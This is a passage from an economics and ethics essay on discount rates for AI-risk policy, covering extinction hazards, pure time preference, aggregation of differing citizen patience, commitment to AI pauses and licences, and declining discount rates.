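Even a large rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret, because both faster expected growth and extinction risk can cause it. If the Ramsey parameter μ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises rates by as much as an extinction risk of about 1% a year. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a third cause. If AI takes over paid work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households will compete for wealth beforehand. In Maresca's model, this competition raises rates well before any breakthrough.

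Interest rates might also stay low even if investors expect transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of what people already buy, they have less reason to save. But if it brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people may save more now to afford them, which would lower rates.

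Traders usually correct a wrong price because they expect to profit when other people notice the mistake. A trader who expects an AI catastrophe could bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds, but would profit only if other investors became alarmed while there was still time to spend the money. Borrowing heavily to enjoy the remaining years is also risky for anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, because by their own estimate they have a 90% chance of surviving and having to repay the debt. A small, well-informed group could therefore believe in a serious risk without moving the market much.

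### Evidence and authority

Suppose a government's best available panel puts p at 5%. Whether a licence is worthwhile still depends on how the outcomes are valued. The highest acceptable p was just under 4% with Ada's utilities, but 97% in Nick Bostrom's calculation for people now alive. Experts on machine learning have no special authority to choose between these valuations, which is the core of the democratic argument that experts should give evidence and elected representatives should decide what to do about it.

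The technocrat can reply that a vote does not change the facts. If Happyville voted 1,000 to nil that its water was poisonous, removing the contaminant still would not lower its cancer rate. A legislature that set p by majority vote would make the same mistake. But this objection applies only to p, so a legislature can accept it and still decide how much risk to tolerate for a given benefit.

The division of labour breaks down because a minister who knows each group's estimates can choose the policy by choosing who sits on the panel. In the deployment example, the launch was worthwhile if p was below 9.9%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was below that figure and the AI experts' median was above it. If those had been estimates for this model, a panel of superforecasters would have led to approval and a panel of AI experts to refusal, with no change in anyone's values.

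A legislature can limit this power by fixing the panel's membership and the method of combining estimates before it sees any numbers. It can also require the panel to publish dissenting estimates and the reasons for them. Neither measure would persuade people who distrust the panel as deeply as the residents of Portney's Happyville distrust their officials. Letting citizens' representatives nominate some of the experts and question all of them might help, because Happyville's residents heard the results from a director they already distrusted.

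## What a discount rate contains and whose impatience should count

A legislature that asks a panel for p and keeps the value judgements for itself must still decide who should choose the discount rate, because the rate combines empirical estimates and value judgements. The table lists the components of the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg, and the allowance that some governments add for the risk that society will end.

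| Part of the rate | Belief or preference | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, g | Belief | Past growth and forecasts, including forecasts about AI |
| Hazard rate, h | Belief | Evidence about what might end society |
| Falling value of extra consumption, μ | Some of each | Studies of income and well-being, and views about inequality |
| Pure time preference, δ | Preference | Moral argument and people's views about the future |

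Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, explains that the standard model uses one parameter, μ, for dislike of risk, of inequality between people alive at the same time, and of inequality between earlier and later people. A government that expects growth and raises μ out of concern for today's poor will therefore also give less weight to money that reaches the future.

### How extinction risk comes to look like impatience

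The hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability that society ends, given that it has survived so far. If h never changes, the probability that society still exists after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. A planner who cares about expected well-being multiplies the well-being of year t by that probability. If the planner also has a pure time preference, the weight on year t is

e^(−δt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(δ + h)t)

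The extinction hazard has the same effect on the discount rate as an equal increase in δ, the rate of pure time preference. Suppose one planner has a δ of 1% and thinks extinction impossible, while another has a δ of zero and puts the hazard at 1% a year. Both discount the future at the same rate, but the first does so because they care less about people who live later, and the second because those people may never exist. Reassuring evidence about asteroids or AI should therefore change only the second planner's rate.

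Freeman and Groom convert predictions about survival into yearly rates with the formula h = −ln(S)/T, where S is the probability of surviving T years. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested in 2003 that humanity had roughly an even chance of surviving the century. That gives −ln(0.5)/100, or about 0.7% a year.

| Origin of the figure | Yearly hazard | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|
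| Stern Review of climate economics | 0.1% | About 9.5% |
| Rees's even odds | 0.7% | About 50% |
| The economist David Newbery, 1992 | 1% | About 63% |

British guidance refers to Newbery's calculation, and HM Treasury's allowance for catastrophic and systemic risks is also one percentage point.

### Why the shortcut fails for AI

Adding h to δ works only if the hazard is constant and policy cannot change it. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI. If the hazard were constant, Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% within three years would imply a hazard of about 40% a year, which would give society less than a 2% chance of lasting a decade. But someone could agree with Williams about the next three years and still expect a society that survived them to be fairly safe.

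When a policy can reduce the risk of catastrophe, including an allowance for that risk in the discount rate can count against the policy, as the licence from the earlier vote shows. Ada thought the licence would halve a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units in 50 years, an expected benefit of 50, at a cost of 10 today. At 2.5%, the British rate without the catastrophe allowance, that benefit is worth 14.5 today, so the licence passes. At a constant 3.5%, which includes the allowance, it is worth 9.0, so the licence fails. A smaller allowance might be fair, since a nuclear war could end society first and make the licence pointless, but the analyst would then need a figure for those other dangers alone.

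An analyst can avoid the problem by modelling survival directly. Suppose AI brings a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, after which the hazard stays at 0.1%, that δ is 0.5%, and that well-being remains at today's level for as long as society lasts. The future is then worth about 153 years of present well-being. A licence that halved the hazard during the first ten years would raise this to about 160, a gain of more than seven years of everyone's present well-being. If the analyst instead puts a permanent 1% into the discount rate, the future is worth about 67 years with or without the licence. This method treats a ten-year danger as permanent, so it cuts the value of the future by more than half and misses the licence's benefit.

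Freeman and Groom recommend modelling a hazard directly whenever it changes over time, responds to policy or moves with consumption. The hazard from AI may do all three, because the progress that could bring very fast growth could also bring the danger. They add that most catastrophes leave survivors. An extra pound does more good for survivors who have become poor, which is a reason to lower the discount rate.

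### Private impatience and individual mortality

Freeman and Groom also exclude two features of private life from δ. One is the impatience people show with their own money. The economists Henderson and Bateman objected in 1995 that ignoring this evidence replaces facts about how people discount with a judgement about how they ought to. Freeman and Groom answer that experiments with small private payments measure the wrong thing. Someone who takes the earlier payment may be short of cash or doubt that the later one will arrive. The same person may take a more impartial view when deciding for society.

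The risk of dying is another reason people may care less about a benefit in 2080, but somebody else will be alive to enjoy it. Newbery's 1% was meant to be the yearly risk that humanity ends. Britain's yearly death rate is also about 1%, which has made the two easy to confuse. A 1% death rate leaves just as many people to benefit in a century if births replace the dead, whereas a 1% yearly risk of extinction means there will probably be nobody left by then.

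To show what is wrong with discounting for mortality, Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with constant populations and identical well-being in every year. Everyone dies at 65 in one society and at 70 in the other, and a newborn immediately takes their place. About 1.54% of the first society and 1.43% of the second die each year. A planner who used these death rates as discount rates would count well-being 50 years from now at 46% of its full value in the first society and 49% in the second. The same number of people would be equally well off in both, so the weights differ only because the first society replaces its members faster.

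A policy's benefits should include the lives it saves or lengthens. This is especially important for AI, which may change mortality. In Bostrom's scenario, where people could expect to live about 1,400 more years, the yearly death rate would fall below 0.1%. A planner who discounted for mortality would then have to value the future more highly, even before counting the extra years of life as a benefit.

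### The case for a rate of zero

With those parts removed, only pure time preference remains. Frank Ramsey thought it should be zero, and in 1928 he called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see why the year of the cure should matter.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that a positive δ conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would be 5% better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Under the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But a planner with a δ of 1% gives well-being a century later only 37% of the weight, and so prefers the worse life. This conflict involves no disagreement about probabilities, so nobody can dismiss it as spurious unanimity. A defender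 of discounting could reply that real policies change which people are born and never move a person from one century to another.

The philosopher John Broome has made another argument, that discounting well-being has absurd implications for the past. If the weight on well-being falls by 1% every year throughout history, a death in 1926 was 2.7 times as bad as a death in 2026. Most people who discount therefore apply δ only to future years, but their judgements then change as time passes.

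Greaves illustrates this with doughnuts. Ben likes all doughnuts equally but cuts the weight of future pleasure by 60% for each day of delay. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday, which he values at 0.4, over two on Wednesday, which he values at 0.32. By Wednesday both days count fully, because neither is in the future, and he wishes he had waited for two, a regret he could have predicted on Monday. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, replies that it may be fair to demand consistency over time from one person but not from a society, whose later members are different people with different loyalties.

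### Caring more about those who come next

Mogensen's own case for a positive δ begins with partiality. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, but doesn't think strangers have lower moral status. Similarly, people alive now might reasonably care most about their children, less about their grandchildren, and progressively less about each later generation.

Derek Parfit made two objections to using kinship to defend ordinary discounting. The first is that family ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because most people would be far more reluctant to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that partiality adds to the concern we owe everybody, so we should never care less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today. Mogensen calculates that a δ of 1.5%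 over 500 years would be justified only if we valued a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. He considers that excessive, so kinship can support discounting only if δ eventually falls towards zero.

Kinship also gives people no reason to discount the well-being of other people's descendants. Mogensen responds by asking what humanity should do together. Two mothers, for example, might be able to rescue two of three drowning children, but only by cooperating. Each mother has one child among the three, and the third is a stranger to both. Together the mothers have most reason to save their own two children, although neither alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Humanity as a whole could likewise give priority to the next generation, because that generation consists of its children.

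This would suit a global agreement on AI better than a national licence. A single legislature has to consider living strangers, because an AI catastrophe would also kill foreigners, so Mogensen's figure of 1,710 is again a serious constraint.

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek defend caring less about well-being the further in the future it lies, including when extinction is at stake. Their reasons include special duties and the way moral concern overlaps. If they are partly relying on the idea that later generations can help look after the people who follow them, that reason applies poorly to extinction, which would remove those later generations too.

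### How much the present would have to give up

Another argument for a positive δ is that perfect impartiality would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, the present generation would have to save more than two-thirds of its income if δ were zero.

A simple model shows where such figures come from. If investment earns a return of r, the Ramsey rule implies that consumption should grow at g = (r − δ)/μ. A society that lives off wealth earning r has to save a share g/r of its income to grow at that rate, so it should save

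(r − δ)/(μr)

With δ at zero, this share is 1/μ, or two-thirds if μ is 1.5. If μ is 1, the value HM Treasury uses, it is the whole of income, which leaves nothing to live on. With a return of 5%, raising δ to 0.5% lowers the share only to 60% when μ is 1.5 and to 90% when μ is 1. Raising μ to 3 with δ at zero lowers it to a third. This supports the economists who, according to Greaves, think that Arrow's result is a reason to change the utility function rather than δ.

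A higher μ limits what the present owes to people who will be richer, but not how much it should sacrifice to prevent extinction. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and well-being stays constant. With δ at zero, the future is worth 1,000 years of present well-being, so a planner would give up a full year of everyone's well-being to reduce the risk of immediate extinction by 0.1 percentage points. To make the same sacrifice, the planner would require a reduction of 0.6 points if δ were 0.5%, and 1.6 points if it were 1.5%.

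Someone can find the first of these exchanges too demanding without concluding that later lives are worth less. Cowen and Parfit pointed out that people can value future well-being equally without accepting a duty to maximise the total. The government could keep δ at zero and use a separate test to limit the burden on the present, as the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher proposes. Freeman and Groom doubt that governments would apply such a test reliably and think a modest δ could be a rough safeguard, though the savings figures show that it would be a very rough one.

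Some economists support a positive δ because the undiscounted sum of an endless stream of well-being can grow without limit, and a planner cannot compare two infinite totals. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that several reasonable-looking conditions for ranking endless streams together imply a positive δ. Partha Dasgupta replied that any positive number would do, however small, so the argument does not favor 0.5% over a billionth of that. In the example above, a hazard that never falls to zero also solves the problem, since the total was 1,000 years with no pure time preference.

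Freeman and Groom give the example of a hospital that could open today or in 140 years, in a world without growth or risk. A planner with a δ of zero doesn't mind which, but most people would want it today. At a δ of 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about two in 140 years, and some people who reject the first judgement will also be unhappy with the second. The example assumes that the later hospital is certain to open, and people may find it hard to ignore the chance that it won't.

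### Citizens' own rates and market rates

A government might avoid these arguments by using the rates at which its citizens already trade present benefits for future ones. The economist William Nordhaus compares this approach to marine biology, since a biologist can study what fish eat without approving of it. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he objected that Stern's call for immediate action depended decisively on combining a near-zero time discount rate with a particular utility function.

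An example adapted from Nordhaus shows how much δ can matter. Suppose a flaw in the climate will reduce consumption by 0.01% forever, starting in 200 years. If μ is 1, removing the flaw is worth about 8% of a year's consumption today when δ is 0.1%, but only about 0.03% when δ is 1.5%. A planner with the lower rate would have to act on uncertain predictions of very small effects in the distant future.

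Market rates also seem to remove the need to combine different people's preferences. Suppose the interest rate is 3%. Patient Ada will save, and impatient Ben will borrow, until each is just willing to exchange £100 now for £103 next year. Millner and Heal show that a perfect market equalises everyone's rate for small exchanges of money, although their underlying patience still differs. The argument is that a democratic government should use the rate its citizens have arrived at.

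But an analyst has to calculate δ from bond yields as r − μg, so the estimate depends on μ and expected growth g as well as the real interest rate r. If r is 2% and μ is 1, δ is 0.5% when g is 1.5%, but 1% when g is 1%. If investors also fear extinction, the estimate will reflect that fear too.

Even a government that cared only about its present citizens' preferences may have reason to use a discount rate below the market rate. When parents save for their children, they also please other people who care about the next generation, but they don't take this into account when deciding how much to save. Freeman and Groom describe a numerical illustration by the economist Frikk Nesje in which this concern for other families' children is only 10–20% stronger than one would infer from people's saving, yet it lowers the efficient discount rate by 20–40%.

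The best argument for market rates is that money spent on a project could earn more elsewhere. If £100 can earn 5% a year elsewhere, it will grow to about £1,150 in 50 years. A climate project that returns 2% will provide only about £270, so future people would prefer the investment. The argument holds only if someone makes the investment and passes on the proceeds, and after extinction there would be nobody to receive them.

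Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, extend the point to irreversible harms, which they think may require a discount rate of zero. One example they give is releasing a powerful AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which may be impossible to undo. Their argument removes one reason for discounting such harms, but it doesn't determine δ. They also cite the objection that a zero rate can encourage governments to postpone protective programmes.

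Citizens' impatience should count most in decisions about their own lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who wants the Knicks to win in 2022 rather than 2030. This preference may be irrational, but supporting the Knicks is irrational too, and anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good should count it. No such preference exists between generations, because the people who are impatient are not the ones who would lose. Ben's 7% discount rate may be a reason to give less weight to his own old age, but it doesn't entitle him to discount the old age of people born in 2060.

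### People who cannot be polled

Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that the line between present and future people is less clear than this suggests, because many of the people who will be alive in 70 years are children now. At a δ of 1.5%, a planner gives a ten-year-old's life at 80 about 35% of the weight of a present 80-year-old's. The post calls this a knockdown argument against discounting future utility. It is at least awkward for anyone who justifies discounting as equal respect for the living, especially since children cannot vote.

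People not yet born have no formal representation. Winter and colleagues propose that US agencies treat them as a separate group when reporting who gains and who loses from a regulation. Giving them votes through proxies would go much further. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 billion people would be born in the next thousand years. Their proxies would outvote the living by more than twelve to one on every question, including how much the living should sacrifice for future people.

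Nobody can ask the unborn what they want, and policies also affect who will be born. A large change in the economy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed. This makes it hard to say that a policy has made any particular future person worse off, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Mogensen accepts the problem but rejects the conclusion that our effects on later well-being don't matter.

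Extinction also raises the question of whether preventing people from existing is a loss. Setting δ to zero does not answer it. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive, for example, gives future generations no weight at any value of δ. The British framework also offers little guidance, because it measures well-being per head. If AI killed a tenth of the population and left the survivors' consumption and well-being unchanged, the average would not change. An analyst would have to count the deaths separately, and would still have no rule for valuing people who were never born.

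### A moral judgement inside a formula

Critics of utilitarianism use "Government House" to describe rule by an elite that applies moral principles the public may not share. An official who sets δ at 0.5% in a technical manual is open to this charge. Few citizens will notice the number, and many of those who do will assume that economists measured it. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* argues more broadly that a single rate is a misleading substitute for the considerations that ought to decide policy.

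Adding up costs and benefits without discounting sets δ at zero, so refusing to choose a number is still a judgement. Using a market rate gives the decision to people with savings. Dasgupta argues that officials should defend their choice by its moral basis, the evidence for it and its practical consequences. He writes that "social ethics contains an irremediably democratic element". Freeman and Groom agree, and treat experts as sources of evidence and argument who have no political authority.

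Freeman and Groom recommend keeping δ at 0.5%. They also want HM Treasury to stop testing very long-term projects with a δ of zero, because they think official guidance should give one unequivocal rate. Departments would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness separately. Those figures would show who bears the costs and when, but a legislator could not tell from them whether the choice of δ had decided the result.

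A department could also report the break-even discount rate, the highest rate at which a policy is still worthwhile. For the licence in the earlier vote, with p at 10%, this rate is about 3.3%, between Ada's 2% and Ben's 7%. With p at 1%, the undiscounted expected benefit is 5 units and the cost is 10, so Cora would vote against the licence even with a discount rate of zero.

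## Why a group with different discount rates cannot have a constant one

A government might try to avoid choosing between patient and impatient citizens by giving weight to both groups' preferences. Suppose that for each year of delay, Dev multiplies the value of well-being by 0.99 and Ella by 0.90, so their rates of pure time preference are about 1% and 11% a year. A planner averages the values they put on each option, giving them equal weight. The amounts in the table are the units of well-being each person would receive.

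| Option | Value to Dev | Value to Ella | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 12 in 5 years | 11.41 | 7.09 | 9.25 |
| 10 in 20 years | 8.18 | 1.22 | 4.70 |
| 12 in 25 years | 9.33 | 0.86 | 5.10 |

The planner prefers 10 now to 12 in five years, but 12 in 25 years to 10 in 20 years. When year 20 arrives, the second choice is the same as the first, so a planner who still weights Dev and Ella equally will take the 10. This happens even though Dev always wants the 12 and Ella always wants the 10. Ella cares so little about anything 20 years away that her objection barely affects the average. With these numbers, the planner prefers the 12 when the choice is at least eight years away and the 10 when it is nearer.

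National governments can't expect their citizens to be equally patient. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country.

### The premises of the theorem

Economists have known since the 1960s that averaging different discount rates causes trouble. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, whose final version appeared in 2015, asked whether any other way of combining them would do better. They made four assumptions:

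1. Everyone shares one stream of consumption, such as the yearly benefits of a public project.
2. Each person values the stream by adding up its utility in every year, discounted at a constant rate of their own.
3. The planner respects the Pareto principle.
4. The planner's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a year later, after an identical first year. It also doesn't depend on what happens in years when the two streams are the same.

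Koopmans showed in 1960 that a planner who meets the fourth condition, and whose ranking has no sudden jumps, must discount at a constant rate. Jackson and Yariv prove that this rate must be one of the citizens' own. If no two citizens have the same rate, the planner must also copy the utility function of the citizen whose rate it uses, so the rule is dictatorial.

Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, had reached a similar result for people who each have their own consumption. In that setting, a planner who respects the Pareto principle and ignores the past can discount at a constant rate only if everyone has the same discount rate.

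"Dictatorial" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary use. Pakhnin points out that in Jackson and Yariv's sense, a dictator is anyone whose preferences happen to match the planner's. A government that always adopted the median citizen's preferences would count as dictatorial, even though a different person could become the median citizen whenever opinions changed.

### Why an average rate fails

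Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, give a short version of the proof for two people with the same utility function. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner must add up the two people's discounted utilities with fixed weights, w and 1 − w. Call their yearly discount factors d₁ and d₂, and the planner's d₀. For the planner's rate to be constant, the weights on well-being one year and two years from now must satisfy

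d₀ = wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂

d₀² = wd₁² + (1 − w)d₂²

Squaring the first equation and subtracting it from the second gives

w(1 − w)(d₁ − d₂)² = 0

So either the two people have the same discount factor or one of them has no weight. Mongin found the same obstacle for beliefs, with states of the world in place of dates and probabilities in place of discount factors.

For Dev and Ella with equal weights, the first equation gives a d₀ of 0.945. Its square is 0.893, but the second equation requires 0.895. This small gap grows with time. After 20 years, a constant factor of 0.945 gives well-being a weight of 0.32, while the average of Dev's and Ella's weights is 0.47.

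A planner who uses a discount factor of 0.945 every year will sometimes overrule both Dev and Ella. Consider a project, adapted from one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, that adds 1 unit now, costs 6 units in 20 years and adds 7 in 40 years. Ella values it at +0.37 because of the immediate gain, and Dev values it at +0.78 because of the distant one. The planner values it at −0.21 and rejects it. Dev and Ella agree for different reasons, as the two groups did about deploying the AI model, but here neither needs to be wrong about any fact.

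This kind of conflict can arise only when the options involve at least three dates. When every option is a single payment at a single date, a planner can use the average discount factor without overruling a unanimous group. The licence in the earlier vote involved only two dates, with a cost today and a possible harm in 50 years, but a real licensing regime would have costs and benefits every year.

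### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 participants each made 38 choices for groups of three. The researchers assigned the discount factors, so they knew every group member was consistent. Each choice set the pay of someone else in the room, not the chooser.

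In one choice, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 per period and the second 0.9. Both would get either 105 cents at once or 160 cents one period later, while the third member got 80 cents regardless. Participants saw what each option was worth to each member. The early payment was worth 105 to both of the first two members, and the later one was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. A companion choice delayed both payments by one period, so the earlier payment was worth 21 to the first member and 95 to the second, and the later one 6 and 130. Someone who adds up the first two members' values will take the earlier payment in the first choice, by 210 to 176, and the later payment in the second, by 136 to 116. Someone who cares only about equality, or only about the worst-off member, will take the earlier payment both times.

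Three-quarters of the participants were present-biased, which means they chose an earlier payment when it was immediate but switched to the later one when both were delayed. Only one of the 60 was consistent throughout. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

No time passed between the two versions of a choice, and the participants saw sums of money instead of waiting for payments. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people balance the interests of patient and impatient people, but weaker evidence that officials would abandon a plan 20 years later.

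### Keeping a plan by changing the weights

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's fourth assumption is too strong. They distinguish three properties. Time consistency means that the planner still prefers a plan made today when its later steps fall due. Time invariance means that the planner uses the same rule of evaluation at every date, counting time from that date. Stationarity means that the planner's ranking of two options on a single day does not change if both are delayed by the same amount.

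A planner who gives weight to people with different discount rates cannot have stationary preferences. Dev and Ella's planner, for example, preferred 10 to 12 when the payoffs were near, but 12 to 10 when both were further off. Because time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, such a planner can have either of them but not both.

To be time-consistent, the planner has to multiply each person's weight every year by that person's discount factor. After 20 years, Dev would have 87% of the weight and Ella 13%. The planner would then value 12 in five years at 10.85, which is more than 10, and so would keep to the original plan. After 50 years, Ella would have less than 1% of the weight.

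This need not be unfair to Ella. Millner and Heal show that it is equivalent to giving both people constant weights and counting their whole lives as they would have valued them at the start. Ella cared most about the early years, and the planner took her impatience seriously then. The argument is reasonable for people who live through the entire plan, but much less convincing for someone just as impatient who is born in year 15, when the planner gives impatient people hardly any say. Millner and Heal consider time invariance more plausible for decisions that pass from one generation to another.

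Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) raise a stronger objection in *Social discount rate*. A planner could be time-consistent by choosing any ranking on the first day and sticking to it, so consistency alone does not make a plan good. They imagine sharing resources between a patient person and one who cares only about today. Under the Pareto principle, the second person gets something on the first day and nothing ever again. The planner would find it hard to keep to that plan on day two, when the second person is hungry. Pakhnin explains that even slight differences in patience lead to the same problem. When people consume separately, every efficient plan eventually leaves almost nothing for anyone except the most patient.

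### Asking for wider agreement

Feng and Ke keep the constant rate and weaken the Pareto principle. Their planner has to follow the current generation's unanimous preference only if every later generation shares it. They assume that children inherit their parents' discount factors but that each generation treats its own lifetime as the present.

This makes a constant rate possible because people born later care about later years without discounting them back to today. By giving those people weight, the planner can add value to later years until the total falls at a steady rate. If everyone has the same utility function, the planner can give positive weight to every person in every generation as long as it is more patient than the least patient citizen. For Dev and Ella, any discount factor above 0.90 would work.

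A person's positive weight may still be very small, even when the planner's discount factor looks like a compromise. Suppose the planner chooses 0.95 and plans for 100 years. Dev's weight in the plan multiplied by 0.99^100 cannot exceed the planner's weight on year 100, which is 0.95^100. Dev's weight can therefore be at most about 1.6%.

Feng and Ke's main result assumes, more realistically, that people also want different things. Over a long enough horizon, the planner must then be more patient than the most patient citizen, so Dev and Ella's planner would need a discount factor above 0.99. Feng and Ke see this as support for a discount rate close to zero. If even one citizen had a δ of zero, as many discounting specialists recommend, the planner could not use any positive δ. The planner could also reject a policy that everyone alive wanted, on behalf of future people whose patience is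 assumed.

Hayashi and Lombardi propose a different condition, consensus Pareto. It requires the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone would still hold it under anyone else's discount rate. They argue that people are not fully responsible for how patient they are, because upbringing and poverty affect it. Under this condition, the planner can average people's utilities, which the ordinary Pareto principle does not allow. But if people's tastes differ enough, the planner's discount rate must still match one person's. If the planner's rule must also treat all citizens equally and avoid sudden jumps, it has to select the rate by rank, such as always taking the lowest, the median or the highest.

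For a government, the median is probably the most practical of these. Someone who already wants a lower rate than the median cannot pull it down further by claiming to want zero. But with only two citizens, the planner must side entirely with Dev or entirely with Ella.

### Rules that do not add up weighted utilities

In 2018, Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique published several criteria for a society with many discount rates. Hayashi and Lombardi describe the most cautious, under which one option beats another only if it is better at every possible discount factor. This criterion never produces a reversal, but it cannot rank 10 now against 12 in five years. A second criterion averages the discounted values, which produces the reversal again.

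A third criterion gives each option the lowest value that anyone puts on it. According to Pakhnin, it respects unanimity and is stationary. In the table, it favours the 10 in both choices because Ella's values are always lower. If the payments were losses, Dev's values would be lower because he gives distant losses more weight. The planner would therefore discount future benefits at Ella's higher rate and future harms at Dev's lower one. Some people may like that for AI, but an analyst could no longer value a policy's benefits and harms separately and add them up.

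A group could also vote on each project. Suppose three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Project A adds 1 unit this year, subtracts 6 next year and adds 6 the year after. Project B adds 2, subtracts 6 and adds 3 over the same three years. The table, based on an example from Jackson and Yariv, shows how much each voter values each project.

| Option | Factor of 0 | Factor of 0.5 | Factor of 1 |
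|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project A | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Project B | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

A majority prefers A to no project, a second majority prefers B to A, and a third prefers no project to B, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. In slides from a talk, Jackson and Yariv (2012) report that laboratory groups voted in such cycles 80 to 100% as often as self-interested voting would predict.

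The cycle disappears if the ballot contains only each voter's ideal plan. Pakhnin reports that the median voter's plan then beats all the others. Voters are in effect choosing a discount rate, and they cannot vote for a plan that is nobody's favourite.

### Commitments that later officials can undo

These reversals matter little for the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. Over three months, Dev's discount factor falls only to 0.997 and Ella's to 0.974. If a government abandoned such a wait halfway through, the reason would more likely be a change in its estimate of p or pressure from developers than impatience.

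A pause that starts years from now is more vulnerable to repeal. Suppose a law orders a pause when AI systems reach some level of capability, and the pause would cost 10 units when it began and bring benefits of 12 units five years later. Dev and Ella's government would support the law if the trigger were at least eight years away, then repeal it as the date approached. A licensing regime with the same costs and benefits could fail less visibly, because the government would always want it to begin in eight years' time and so might postpone it forever.

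A government that expects this may not prepare at all. Valued today, taking the 12 in year 25 instead of the 10 in year 20 gains the group 0.40 units. Spending 0.2 units now to train inspectors would therefore be worthwhile if the later government kept to the plan, but wasted if it did not. A long safety research programme is more likely to survive if its largest costs come first, because when officials review it later, most of what remains will be benefits.

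Legal institutions can sometimes bind later governments to a plan, as Heal and Millner (2013) note in *Discounting under Disagreement*. They also show that if any change needs everyone's consent, an efficient plan will last, because every change would leave somebody worse off. In year 20, for example, Dev would veto taking the 10, because he would lose 1.41 units. But Heal and Millner also ask why the first year's preferences should have special authority over all later ones.

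Another reason not to require unanimity for AI is that a veto could stop a government from relaxing a licence when new evidence lowers p. A large developer would have a motive to use that veto if the licence protected it from smaller rivals. A better law would name the test results that would justify lifting the licence and require a large majority to lift it for any other reason. Later officials could then respond easily to new evidence, but would find it hard to lift the licence out of impatience.

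In most countries, a future legislature could still repeal that law by an ordinary vote. If it later regretted the repeal and restored the licence, that would not undo the harm from a dangerous model released in the meantime.

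## Why the discount rate may decline with time

Dev and Ella's planner discounted distant years at a lower rate than near ones, and abandoned the plan when the distant years arrived. Yet by 2014 Britain, France, Norway and Denmark had all adopted discount rates that decline with time. The main argument for declining rates starts from uncertainty about which rate will turn out to be right, not from differences in patience.

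### Averaging discount factors

Suppose the right rate for the next century is either 1% or 7%, and a planner thinks the two equally likely. It is tempting to use 4%, the average. But a planner who wants to know the expected present value of a benefit has to average the two present values. With continuous compounding, £1 in t years is worth e^(−rt) at a rate of r, so the planner's discount factor is

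D(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)

The table applies this to a benefit of £1,000.

| Years away | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Whole-period rate | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £990 | £932 | £961 | 3.96% | 3.91% |
| 10 | £905 | £497 | £701 | 3.56% | 3.13% |
| 50 | £607 | £30 | £318 | 2.29% | 1.28% |
| 100 | £368 | £0.91 | £184 | 1.69% | 1.01% |

The whole-period rate is the constant rate that would give the same average value. It falls as the period lengthens because compounding makes the 7% case a negligible part of the average. Over a century, that case contributes less than £1 to the two cases' total of £369, so the average is close to half of the benefit's value at 1%. A planner who used 4% throughout would value the benefit at £18. Over longer periods, the rate keeps falling towards 1%, the lowest rate the planner thinks possible.

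The forward rate is the yearly rate at which the discount factor falls at a particular date. It is lower than the whole-period rate, which also covers the earlier years when the rate was higher. An analyst who applied the forward rate of 1.01% to the whole century would value the benefit at about £362, roughly twice the correct figure.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used this kind of average to combine the answers of the 2,160 economists in his survey, giving each answer equal weight. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a curve with a hump at fairly low rates and a long tail of high ones. For that distribution, the forward rate at time t is

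m / (1 + tσ²/m)

where m is the mean answer and σ the standard deviation. In the survey m was 3.96% and σ was 2.94%. The forward rate is therefore 3.96% at first, 3.25% after ten years, 1.89% after 50 and 1.24% after 100. If all the economists had agreed, σ would be zero and the rate would never change.

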